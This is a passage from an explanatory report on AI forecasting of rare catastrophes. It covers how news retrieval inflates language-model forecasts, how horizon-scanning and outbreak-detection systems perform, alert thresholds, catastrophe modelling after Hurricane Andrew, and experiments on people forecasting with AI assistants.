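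This helps reconcile Payne's results with those of Ge and colleagues, whose reasoning models were hardly affected by gain or loss wording in plain money gambles. A model that handles the odds correctly in a textbook problem may do so less consistently in a story about a border, and questions to a ministry's forecaster will nearly always include a story.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the most recent test, found only part of the human pattern. Prospect theory described the choices of eight out of nine models better than the alternatives did, and most models preferred a sure payment to a gamble with the same average payoff. But they showed little loss aversion. People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size, while the estimates for the models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 times. A good fit to prospect theory is therefore a poor guide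 to how a model will treat a rare disaster.

### When news helps and when it misleads

Researchers test language models for availability bias by asking for a probability, then asking again after mentioning a recent case of the same outcome. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) records the answers on an 11-point percentage scale. If the points are evenly spaced, the lowest answer above zero is 10%, or 20 times the virus's yearly chance, so the test couldn't detect the errors that matter most to the ministry. A recent case can also be real evidence, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias. News searches expose forecasting models in actual use to recent cases in much the same way, and researchers can check the resulting forecasts against what happened.

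In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions about events in 2025, first on their own and then with up to ten news snippets per question. The figures below are the four models' average accuracy on yes-or-no answers.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
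| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Each category had only 25 questions, so small differences mean little. GPT-5, the newest model, went from 94 correct answers to 99 and did no worse in any category, while the other three models each lost between three and six correct answers. This may be because better models are better at interpreting the news.

I use accuracy because some of the published Brier scores can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news. If it gave each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, its Brier score could be at most (0.88 × 0.25) + (0.12 × 1) = 0.34, but the paper gives 0.40. The model may have reported its confidence in the answer "no" instead of the probability of "yes" that the formula needs.

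One forecasting question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the slowness of policy. After it was given headlines from April and May that presented a rise to 150% as likely, it switched to yes. The headlines described a possible increase, and the model gave too little weight to the steps a government would still have to take to impose it.

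In another failure, a model first correctly took "MATS" to be an academic programme, but its search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it answered as if the question were about lorries. A model could omit an obscure hazard from a forecast in the same way if the hazard shares a name or abbreviation with something popular.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, studied news searches on a larger scale. They ran small open models on 500 ForecastBench questions, with access to 17.4 million news articles available before each forecast. Only 15% of the events happened, but the average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five.

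That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because it probably used different questions for each level of coverage, and events that attract coverage may also be more likely to happen. In a fairer test, Lu and Zhang ran the same model on all 500 questions with and without a news search. The model's average forecast was 33% without news and 49% with it. A second model's average rose from 42% to 48%.

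News made the models slightly better at telling events that happened from events that didn't. Given one of each, the first model assigned the higher probability to the event that happened 71% of the time without news and 72% with it. But the average forecast also rose sharply, and the Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Lu and Zhang think the model treated any article on the topic as strong evidence. In separate experiments, they found that planted false articles could shift the forecasts.

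The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable connections inside a model), far fewer than leading systems. GPT-5 benefited from news in Karkar and Chopra's test, so a system like Cassi's may not inflate its forecasts by 16 percentage points.

The slant of the coverage matters as well as the amount. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) gave four models English-language news for 111 prediction-market questions related to Ukraine. The news pushed their forecasts about territory in the wrong direction 64–72% of the time. A model that already knew the outcomes made the same errors at the same rate, which suggests the bias came mainly from the articles.

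### Dangers with and without headlines

These findings suggest that a model may assign too high a probability to a danger that newspapers discuss every week, while a danger that nobody writes about gets no such boost. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured the effect on rare catastrophes.

Suppose the ministry asks about two threats, each of which would kill 2 million people. A strain of bird flu that is often in the news has a 1-in-400 chance each year, and the respiratory virus, which gets no coverage, has a 1-in-200 chance. The correct expected tolls are 5,000 deaths a year for the bird flu and 10,000 for the virus. If the coverage leads the tool to triple its probability for the bird flu, the bird flu's expected toll rises to 15,000 and the virus falls to second place, even though the tool's estimate for the virus is correct.

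Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe the same pattern in people. If the asymmetry holds for catastrophes, a forecaster that searches the news would err in the same direction as the officials, so its agreement with them would be weak evidence that they were right. A search that also favours recent articles would make this worse. Scanning systems that depend on news could have the same weakness.

The effect may be weaker than expected, for two reasons. Language models overestimated rare disasters in the simulated city, where there was no news, so a lack of coverage doesn't guarantee a low forecast. A lack of coverage can also be good evidence that an event is unlikely. If nobody has reported that a minister is about to resign, a low probability is sensible. But a lack of reports is much weaker evidence about a virus that hasn't yet infected anyone.

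The effect would also depend on how the officials use the tool. A ministry that asked only about the virus would not notice the error, because it appears in comparisons with better-known dangers.

### Starting from base rates

Lu and Zhang tried two ways to limit the damage from news, both with the same small model as in the first two rows of this table.

| Method | Average forecast | Brier score |
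|---|---|---|
| No news | 33% | 0.159 |
| News | 49% | 0.250 |
| News, with a base-rate instruction and stricter choice of articles | 39% | 0.184 |
| News, with a separate forecast from each article | not given | 0.222 |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0.127 |

In the base-rate instruction, the researchers told the model that most questions of this kind resolve "no", that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen, and that it should move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. Most of the harm disappeared, but the researchers also selected articles more strictly at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the instruction.

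Neither method did as well as the same model with no news, and none of the four did as well as a constant forecast of 15%. The last comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knew the 15% figure until the questions resolved, but it shows how little the news helped these small models.

A base-rate instruction is also better at correcting alarm than neglect. It would lower an inflated bird flu forecast, which might return the virus to its proper rank among the risks. But it can't raise the forecast for a virus whose base rate the model has already set too low, and telling the model that most such questions resolve "no" could lower that forecast further. To correct the neglect, the ministry would have to give the model the base rate.

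### One article at a time

In the second method, the model makes one forecast from each article and one with no article, and the system takes the median, so five reports of the same rumour can no longer reinforce one another in a single prompt. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, a smaller gain than with the base-rate version.

Taking the median can still remove the influence of the one article that matters, so the ministry should also look at the separate forecasts and have someone read the article behind any outlier.

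Officials who want to know whether an article affected a model's forecast should remove it from the prompt and run the forecast again, because reading the model's explanation is less reliable. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed influential sources from a forecasting model's prompt, and the forecast often changed while the written reasoning stayed the same. An explanation can still show whether a model has considered a particular threat.

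### More models or more sources

Combining several models does little to reduce a bias they share. Lu and Zhang's two models had average forecasts of 49% and 48% when given news, so averaging them would have given 48.5%, still more than three times the true rate. Lu and Zhang didn't test whether combining models improved the Brier score, which it could do by cancelling random errors.

The Ukraine study offers a more promising approach, which is to add Ukrainian military analysis to the English-language news. This reduced the bias in every model that didn't already know the outcomes, although overall accuracy improved only partially and the improvement varied by model. For the virus, the ministry might add veterinary reports and foreign-language sources to its news search, which would be a better use of the money than having several models read the same ten English articles.

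### Telling a model about its bias

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that explaining the availability bias to students barely improved their estimates. Warnings to language models have had mixed results. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor, the models' answers improved modestly, but adding useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and two large open models on several kinds of bias. Instructions meant to reduce bias greatly weakened the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list. On judgment problems such as estimating a probability after seeing an irrelevant number, the instructions reduced accuracy by 4.4%. In a separate comparison task, reordering the options changed between 30% and 66% of the models' choices. The ministry should therefore shuffle the list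 and ask again if it uses a model to rank its sixty hazards.

Describing a bias in a prompt may sometimes cause a language model to show it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstracts of papers about loss aversion. The more loss aversion a paper reported in people, the more the models showed in their choices, although the papers described it as a bias. The researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, which makes the result less surprising. Still, a ministry that includes a report on public neglect of pandemics in a prompt should check that the report doesn't lower the model's estimate of pandemic risk.

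Researchers with access to a model's internal activity have other options. Huang and colleagues found patterns of activity associated with each kind of bias and adjusted them while the model was running, which cut biased answers by 26–32%. For one of the two models, correcting judgment biases this way also reduced performance on other tasks by up to 19 percentage points. Sarfati and colleagues trained a separate program to read a probability from a model's internal activity, without changing the model. These probabilities were much better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities. Neither method is available to a ministry that rents a model over the internet and can see only its answers.

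Payne's results suggest an easier check: ask the model the same question once as a story and once as bare numbers. The numbers alone shouldn't replace the story, because Merrill and colleagues found that COVID-19 forecasts improved when models were told what the figures described. But if the model's advice on the virus changes only because the story stresses lives lost instead of lives saved, officials should not rely on it.

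They can check for the coverage effect in a similar way. The ministry would first get forecasts for all sixty hazards without a news search, then repeat them with one and record how far each forecast moved. If bird flu rose from 0.25% to 0.75%, officials should be able to identify a new fact that justifies the change, such as confirmed spread between people. If they find only more articles, the first figure is probably the better one for the ranking. The two figures for the virus may well be identical, but that wouldn't confirm the forecast, because the search would have found no articles.

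## AI in horizon scanning and early warning

Checking a forecast for bias only helps with hazards that are on a ministry's list. If a respiratory virus isn't on the list, officials won't ask about it.

Two kinds of system could still warn people who neglect unlikely catastrophes. An early-warning system monitors a known kind of danger, as a tide gauge does for tsunamis, and alerts someone who can act. Horizon scanning looks for dangers that are not yet on the agenda. The two overlap. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, note that scanning often concentrates on known risks, which somebody is usually watching already. Some organisations also look for "wild cards", which are less likely but would have a high impact.

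### Asking what is missing

Asking more questions would not close the gap. An AI forecaster could answer 11,700 questions every week, one for each of 60 hazards in each of 195 countries, but every answer would concern a hazard already on the list. Adding a question about "something else" would produce a probability, like Samotsvety's 21% for the unexpected, but would not help officials decide where to look.

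Asking a language model which hazards the list leaves out would be more useful. A model might well have suggested a coronavirus to the British planners who prepared only for an influenza pandemic, because scientists had been writing about SARS and MERS for years. But the suggestions can be rather generic. In April 2024, Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot what weak signals might give early warning of an outbreak. It listed fever cases in emergency departments, social media trends, mosquito activity and odd behaviour in animals. It gave a practically identical answer when they asked what might show that a disease would spread beyond the initial outbreak. Newer models would probably do better.

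Even a perfect list of possible threats wouldn't show when or where one of them had started. To detect that, a tool has to scan new reports as they come in and flag the ones that deserve a person's attention. It can do this without the name of the disease by searching for a broad category such as "pneumonia of unknown cause".

### Sentinel's weekly search

Sentinel, a small non-profit, scans the news for signs of global catastrophes. Nuño Sempere, a co-founder of Samotsvety, runs it with Rai Sur. Sentinel processes millions of news items a week, and NunoSempere's *Eye of Sauron*, the description of its software, gives the main steps:

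1. Programs collect items from Google News, the news database GDELT, a Chinese military news site, Wikipedia's page on current events and several other sources.
2. Language models filter the items for events that could kill more than a million people, and for precursors of such events.
3. The software groups similar items together.
4. A person goes through the results, saving the important ones and dismissing the rest.
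5. Forecasters discuss what is left and estimate probabilities, which Sentinel publishes in a weekly newsletter.

This reverses the usual order of forecasting, because the questions follow from the news. If the software detected a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, forecasters could ask how likely the cluster was to exceed 1,000 cases within a month. Their answer would have the same strengths and weaknesses as any other forecast.

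The second step is the hardest to get right. An early report of the ministry's virus might describe a few dozen patients and no deaths, so the language model would have to classify it as a possible precursor. A model that assessed articles only by the harm they describe would discard it.

Sentinel does all this cheaply. The fundraising post *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025) describes a budget of about $300,000 a year, five part-time forecasters and roughly $500 a month in fees for using AI models. Sentinel's leaders want to monitor about 100,000 Reddit forums, but even a shallow reading costs around 50 cents per forum, or $50,000 for all of them. They have found that a cheap model can do the first pass, leaving only the promising material for a more expensive one. They also want the forecasters to spend less time reading and more time deciding what the software should look for.

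The evidence on Sentinel's accuracy is thin. The post gives a Brier score of 0.1777 and acknowledges that it is unclear what to compare this with, since the forecasters don't select questions by difficulty. If 23% of the questions resolved "yes", someone who answered 23% every time would get almost the same score, 0.177. The post cites no outside evaluation.

A Brier score also can't measure how well the language models filter reports. If they discard the first report of a new virus, no forecaster writes a question about it, and the score stays the same. Sentinel's leaders estimate that full funding would reduce existential risk by 0.035 percentage points, but the estimate comes from their own model, and they accept that it might be too optimistic.

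### What the scanners found in December 2019

The most famous success claimed for AI in early warning is the detection of COVID-19. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier et al., 2020) reviewed what three systems had detected in December 2019.

ProMED, which dates from 1994, is run by a worldwide network of experts who write and check reports of outbreaks. HealthMap, from Boston Children's Hospital, is partly automated. PADI-web is an automated French system for monitoring animal diseases. Both search Google News for disease names and symptoms. The table also includes BlueDot, a Canadian company that sells outbreak warnings.

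| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2019 | The earliest patient in the first study of confirmed cases falls ill |
| 30 December | ProMED reports the outbreak, citing a Chinese online source |
| 31 December | Health officials in Wuhan announce 27 cases of "pneumonia of unknown cause" |
| 31 December | HealthMap finds one English article; PADI-web finds two in English and one in Chinese |
| 31 December | BlueDot alerts its clients |
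| 9 January 2020 | Officials identify a new coronavirus |

The system that relied most on people detected the outbreak one day before the study's two automated systems, which found the news on the day officials announced it. Valentin and colleagues conclude that local experts are crucial for detecting new diseases. One outbreak and a one-day lead are weak evidence for ranking the systems in general, but they don't support the popular story that AI noticed the pandemic before anyone else.

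The 31 December date for BlueDot's alert comes from a secondary source, *An Analysis of Body Language of Patients Using Artificial Intelligence*, which also criticizes press coverage of the company for undervaluing the contribution of human scientists. Another review, *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI*, credits BlueDot with a lead of about a week over the official acknowledgement of a new coronavirus. The two accounts are compatible, but an alert on 31 December was not a full day ahead of Wuhan's announcement of the pneumonia cases.

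According to *Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19*, BlueDot's software searches news reports in 65 languages, along with blogs, airline ticket data and reports of animal disease, but trained epidemiologists also examine the results before clients see them. Once the outbreak was known, researchers working with BlueDot used airline data to forecast where the disease might go next, listing the 20 most common destinations for travellers flying from Wuhan.

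PADI-web's result is the most interesting for a ministry worried about unlisted dangers, because the system wasn't designed to find human diseases. Valentin and colleagues examined 275 relevant articles that it had collected up to 26 January. Searches for symptoms had found 55% of them, and searches for particular animal diseases had found the rest, often because a journalist had compared the outbreak with bird flu or mentioned that doctors had ruled bird flu out. An automated search can therefore find something its designers never listed, although here this depended partly on luck.

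The researchers suggest adding words such as "mystery" and "unknown" to the searches. Before officials identified the virus, such words made up 29% of the terms articles used for the disease. But journalists also write about mystery illnesses that turn out to be food poisoning, so a wider search would produce more false alarms.

The early COVID-19 outbreak is hard to use as a test of newer tools. In *Using WeChat, a Chinese Social Media App, for Early Detection*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) plotted how often terms such as the Chinese word for SARS appeared on WeChat from mid-November 2019. They already knew which words mattered, whereas an official watching at the time would have had to follow thousands. Current language models have a similar advantage because their training data include many articles about COVID-19, so a model that flags the Wuhan reports today may only be reproducing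 what was in those articles.

The ministry could run a fairer test by planting invented reports in its news feed. If it added 100 reports of fictional outbreaks, accidents and other unlisted dangers, and the filter caught 90, the true catch rate for reports like those would probably lie between 83% and 94%. Someone other than the filter's designers should write the reports, and staff would have to remove them before anyone acted on them.

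### One real signal in a thousand

A filter that catches 90% of real signals sounds reliable. Suppose that it also wrongly flags 5% of everything else, and that one news item in 1,000 is a real signal. The share of its alerts that are real is

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 1.8%.

Of 100,000 items, 100 are real signals, and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900, so staff would have to dismiss about 55 false alarms for every real signal they found.

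Hospital screening can also produce mostly false alarms. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* describes a test in which language models searched patient records for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. One version of Google's Gemma detected 87.5% of the cases and correctly ruled out 98.4% of the other records. Only 17% of its alerts were correct, because the condition was rare. When the researchers left out discharge information, the model detected 95% of cases, but the share of correct alerts fell to 11%.

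Good results on a collection of mostly relevant articles can therefore be misleading. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tested how well language models could pick out news articles about the mpox epidemic. All the models agreed closely with the reference answers, though human coders and simpler classifiers trained for the task did better. But 64% of the articles were relevant, and at that rate 97% of the imaginary filter's alerts would be right, instead of 1.8%.

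The ministry can make the filter stricter or looser, usually by changing how confident the software must be before it raises an alert. These are invented but plausible settings for the same 100,000 items:

| Setting | Real signals caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Strict | 60 | 500 | 11% |
| Original | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Loose | 99 | 19,980 | 0.5% |

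The best alert threshold for each user depends on the cost of checking an alert and the value of catching a real signal early. If checking costs $50 and catching a real signal early is worth $10,000 on average, an alert is worth checking when it has at least a 0.5% chance (50/10,000) of being real.

The ministry should apply that rule to the extra alerts from each change of setting, because the loose setting looks almost acceptable when all its alerts are counted together (nearly 0.5% are real). Moving from the strict to the original setting adds 30 real signals and 4,495 false alarms, so about 0.7% of the extra alerts are real, just enough to justify the cost. Moving from the original to the loose setting adds nine real signals and 14,985 false alarms, so the ministry would spend about $750,000 on extra checks to gain $90,000.

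A higher value for each real signal would justify a looser filter. If officials think one of the nine extra signals could be the first sign of a virus that kills 2 million people, $10,000 is far too low a value. But someone still has to read the alerts, and a team that can check 500 a week can't use 20,000.

A second filter can ease this conflict. If another reader with the same error rates checks the original filter's 5,085 alerts, 81 real signals and about 250 false alarms remain, so about a quarter of the remaining alerts are real. Language models make a second reading cheap, which is why Sentinel uses a weaker model followed by a stronger one. However, the two filters together miss 19 real signals instead of 10. The calculation also assumes that they don't share a weakness, such as a tendency to dismiss reports from obscure local newspapers.

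Most correct outbreak alerts are not followed by a catastrophe. If one new respiratory virus in twenty goes on to kill 2 million people, officials who respond to correct alerts will see no catastrophe nineteen times out of twenty, and they may become more likely to ignore the next warning.

### Reading 35,546 articles

Health agencies face this choice of threshold every day. Many use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that the World Health Organization (WHO) developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It collects news, social media posts and official web pages, sorts them by disease, place and language, and lets each agency choose which items to read. allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026) reports that more than 125 countries now use it.

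The clearest evidence on how widely to search comes from Germany's Robert Koch Institute, a public health institute whose officers normally read articles from 56 chosen sources. For two weeks in July 2023, an evaluator also read everything from more than 1,000 sources. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two searches using the 20 signals that the institute reported in that time.

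| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to read | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals found, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The wider search found one more signal and had a median lead of half a day. At 30 seconds an article, the narrow search would take about nine and a half hours over the two weeks, and the wider one almost 300 hours. If cases of a disease double every three days, acting half a day sooner means facing about 11% fewer cases. The time gained therefore has some value, but few institutes could spare the staff for the wider search.

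A language model could do that reading, which seems the best argument for using one. But if the model caught 90% of the signals and wrongly flagged 2% of the other articles, it would reduce the 35,546 articles to about 725 and pass on, on average, only 14 of the 16 signals, fewer than the 15 in the officers' short list. It would do better if several articles covered each signal, because it would have several chances to detect it. People could sensibly keep reading the 56 sources while the model searches the rest.

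The German figures come from a comparison with 20 signals that the institute itself had reported, so they leave out any outbreak that everybody missed. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the true catch rates may be lower. With only 20 signals, the ranges are also wide, at 53–88% for the narrow search and 58–92% for the wide one.

South Korea's disease control agency has published results from a longer period in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Eight trained staff used EIOS between June and October 2023. They received 99,945 items and picked out 2,844 signals. After checking these, they identified 425 events that might threaten the country, about one for every 235 items.

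The agency detected eight of these events before WHO posted them on its official sites, with an average lead of 20 days. The eight included dengue in Chad (41 days), diphtheria in Guinea (38) and Nipah virus in India (16). This lead is an advantage for a government that would otherwise wait for the posting. But WHO's staff also use EIOS and may have been verifying the same reports, so the agency may not have known about the outbreaks 20 days before WHO did.

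The agency learned of seven other events from WHO's postings and had not classed a further five as events at all. All eight events it found early were known diseases or conditions, and dengue alone accounted for 26% of the 425 events. These are good results for an early-warning system, but they are little evidence that it would find something new.

In both countries, software gathered and sorted the articles, and people decided which ones mattered. *Public health round-up* describes an October 2025 upgrade to EIOS that added AI to the analysis. WHO also lists language models among its methods for extracting figures, such as the number of suspected cases, from web pages and documents. The German and Korean results date from 2023, so they can't show whether these additions help.

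The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reports, from research it calls exploratory, that AI can pull together scattered information about outbreaks faster than people can. Consoli, Bertolini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Health Perspectives*, also want people to keep the final responsibility. Quick summaries are useful to officials who already know about an outbreak, but to correct neglect, a model would have to pick out the first report from thousands of irrelevant ones, which is harder.

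### Old wars and new ones

Conflict forecasting shows why a system's record on continuing dangers should be judged separately from its record on new ones. ViEWS, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month, up to three years ahead. Recent violence is one of the strongest predictors these models have, so they tend to forecast continuing wars much better than new outbreaks.

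Suppose 30 of 150 countries are at war. Over the next year, 27 of those wars continue and three end, while three of the 120 peaceful countries go to war. A forecaster who predicts no change identifies 27 of the 30 countries at war that year, and 27 of the forecaster's 30 warnings are right. Both rates are 90%, but the forecast misses all three new wars and warns governments only about wars they already knew about.

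A ministry that wants warning of new wars should therefore ask how ViEWS performs in countries that have recently been at peace, and how many false alarms the ministry would have to accept. In the example, only one peaceful country in 40 goes to war, so a model that predicted two of the three new wars but wrongly flagged a tenth of the countries that stayed at peace would raise about 12 false alarms.

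The distinction between new events and updates also matters for disease. Over six months in 2023, 115 of the 223 signals that the Robert Koch Institute's team reported were updates on events it already knew about. Such updates are useful, but counting them together with new events could make a scanner look better at discovery than it is.

### What nobody has written down

The practical case for wide scanning is strong. The German officers read their sources on weekday mornings, and Martín-Sánchez and colleagues found that their selections sometimes depended on who was on duty. Software can scan sources through the weekend, in dozens of languages, and apply the same instructions to every article. This consistency doesn't help if the instructions are bad, but the ministry can change them and run the same articles again.

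A scanner can find a danger only after someone has recorded it. The earliest known COVID-19 patient fell ill 29 days before ProMED's report. Faster software could have found the public news of the outbreak a day or so earlier. To detect the outbreak weeks earlier, somebody in a hospital would have had to notice that the pneumonia cases were unusual, test for a cause and report them.

Some information also isn't public. Four of the 20 German signals came from restricted official channels, which EIOS could not have searched however many news sources it had. An agency that cut its contacts with foreign health officials to pay for a better scanner might well receive fewer warnings.

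Scanners would often be most valuable in the places with the fewest records. Kim and colleagues found few or no events in parts of Africa and East Asia, and suggest that weak surveillance, too few laboratories and language barriers may explain this. A lack of recorded events could mean that a region is healthy or that nobody there is testing. If officials assume the region is healthy, the scanner will make them more confident about the places they know least about. Heavy news coverage can also inflate the probabilities that language models give, so combining a scanner with an AI forecaster could favour well-reported countries at both stages.

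By 2030, WHO (2026) wants every country to be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance. Its strategy combines EIOS with a network that helps countries sequence pathogens' genes and with support for national surveillance. The target looks out of reach without that network and support. For the ministry's virus, an automated search of the world's news might save a day or two once the first article appears, but there may be no article unless a doctor in a provincial hospital has a laboratory to send a sample to.

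## Whether a better estimate changes priorities

The ministry could leave its budget unchanged even if the provincial hospital had a laboratory, the scanner flagged the hospital's report and the AI forecaster returned an accurate probability. Something similar happened before 1992, when most American insurers ignored estimates of rare hurricane losses that a company was already selling.

### Hurricane Andrew and the $7 billion ceiling

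Hurricane Andrew hit Florida on 24 August 1992. Within hours AIR Worldwide, which had built a computer model of hurricane losses, estimated that insurers might pay up to $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for the company, recall that most of the industry didn't believe it. The final bill was $15.5 billion. Churney and Ma count eleven insurers that failed, while Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) counts twelve and adds that the country's largest home insurer survived only because its parent company put in emergency capital.

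Insurance & Technology reports that insurers had come to regard $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost them. Before 1989 no disaster anywhere had cost them more than $1 billion, and many firms projected future losses from their own past claims even though the coast was filling with people and houses. A Swiss Re executive quoted in Business Insurance's *Hurricane Andrew impacted how industry models catastrophe risks* (2012) blames complacency after two fairly quiet decades.

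Clark's catastrophe model was five years old when Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992. It had about 30 clients, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017), and its simulated storms included Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion. In *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers* (1992), Clark wrote that Andrew was far from the "Big One" and should have surprised nobody in the business. Insurers had been able to buy a usable estimate for years, but most changed their priorities only after the disaster.

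### Ten thousand simulated years

A catastrophe model replaces the short record of real losses with a long record of simulated ones. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model generates thousands of possible years, drawing the number, paths and strength of storms from what scientists know about hurricanes.
2. For each storm, it calculates the wind at every building the insurer covers.
3. Engineering formulas turn the wind into damage, and the terms of each policy turn the damage into a payout.
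4. The model adds up the payouts for each year and sorts the years from best to worst.

An imaginary insurer might get these results from 10,000 simulated years:

| Number of years | Payout in each year |
|---|---|
| 9,800 | $0 |
| 150 | $200 million |
| 50 | $2 billion |

The average payout is (150 × $200 million + 50 × $2 billion) / 10,000 = $13 million a year, so the insurer must collect at least that much in premiums for hurricanes. But it also has a 0.5% chance each year of owing $2 billion. To survive such a year, it needs capital of its own or reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy. If it had looked only at its last twenty years of claims, it would have had a 67% chance of finding no hurricane losses.

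After Hurricane Andrew, credit-rating agencies, policymakers and company boards began to require insurers to estimate their catastrophe losses and show that they could pay them. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, the firms setting hurricane and earthquake premiums shifted from long records of past losses towards models. Premiums and deductibles rose sharply. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) also credits the storm with a state catastrophe fund, stricter building codes and an influx of new reinsurance capital into Bermuda.

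This is encouraging for the fifth claim, because the estimates did eventually change what people paid for, after somebody with power over the insurers demanded them. Some of the changes moved the risk without reducing it, though. Unlike a ministry, which can't stop covering its citizens, insurers could cancel policies and try to leave Florida. When they did, the state had to set up an insurer of last resort.

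Churney and Ma note that only three very small Florida insurers failed after the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, and partly credit the models. The new capital must have helped too. Churney and Ma also acknowledge that after heavy losses in later years, critics within the industry complained that the models were wrong too often and doubted the science behind the updates.

Insurers ignored new forecasting models in 1992, but by 2015 some worried that the industry relied on them too heavily. The insurer Amlin announced research with Oxford academics on this danger in a GlobeNewswire press release, *(Re)insurance Decision-Makers Are Over-reliant, on “Autopilot,” Overly Trusting of Models* (2015). A ministry could make both mistakes with an AI forecaster.

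### Forecasting with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on people who forecast with the help of a language model. In November 2023, 991 people who could consult an AI assistant forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would cross the Mediterranean in December. One group's assistant, based on GPT-4 Turbo, was told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group's assistant used the same model but was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group's assistant used a weaker model that refused to forecast.

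One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, confused many people and distorted the results, so the researchers also calculated the average errors without it.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Both GPT-4 assistants reduced people's errors by about a quarter across all six questions. Without the Bitcoin question, the good assistant reduced them by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Yet the biased assistant's own forecasts were very poor. It overestimated migrant crossings by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

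Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that talking through the numbers made people think harder, whatever the quality of the advice. Another possibility is that few people know roughly how many commercial flights are in the air on a given day, so even a poor assistant can rule out their wildest guesses. Ruling out wild guesses would not help officials much in deciding whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200.

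The biased assistant looks worse when the group's accuracy is measured with medians, which wild guesses hardly affect. Without the Bitcoin question, the group with the biased assistant scored 0.28 on this measure and the control group 0.15 (lower is better). The assistant may have helped the worst forecasters while making the typical one less accurate. This analysis was unplanned, and the study had no group without AI and no questions about rare events.

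*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small later study, suggests that the benefit depends on how people use the tool. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to answer forecasting questions from the prediction market Polymarket, some with a language model and some without, then sorted those who had a model by how they had worked with it.

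| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The AI models alone (average) | 4 | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who used the AI to check a guess did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The nine who argued with it nearly matched the market. Ming calls this a pilot, and it can't show that the working style caused the difference, because each group had only nine people and a researcher sorted them afterwards. The people who argued with the AI were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong.

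Even so, the result is a warning to officials who already think the virus has a 1-in-1,000 chance and want the AI to confirm it. They would do better to write down their figure, get the AI's forecast separately and then ask it for the strongest case against both estimates.

### Who believes the number

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) concludes from a review of economic experiments that people neither consistently distrust AI nor consistently defer to it. Results can conflict even on a single subject, such as stock market forecasting. *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes a study of 3,600 Americans in which people preferred forecasts from human analysts. But *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (National Law Review, 2025), which discusses a large MIT review, names forecasting stock trends as a task for which people readily turn to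 AI.

The findings on feedback matter more to the ministry. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions on physics, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants could not tell the reliable AI from the unreliable one, which persuaded them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively.

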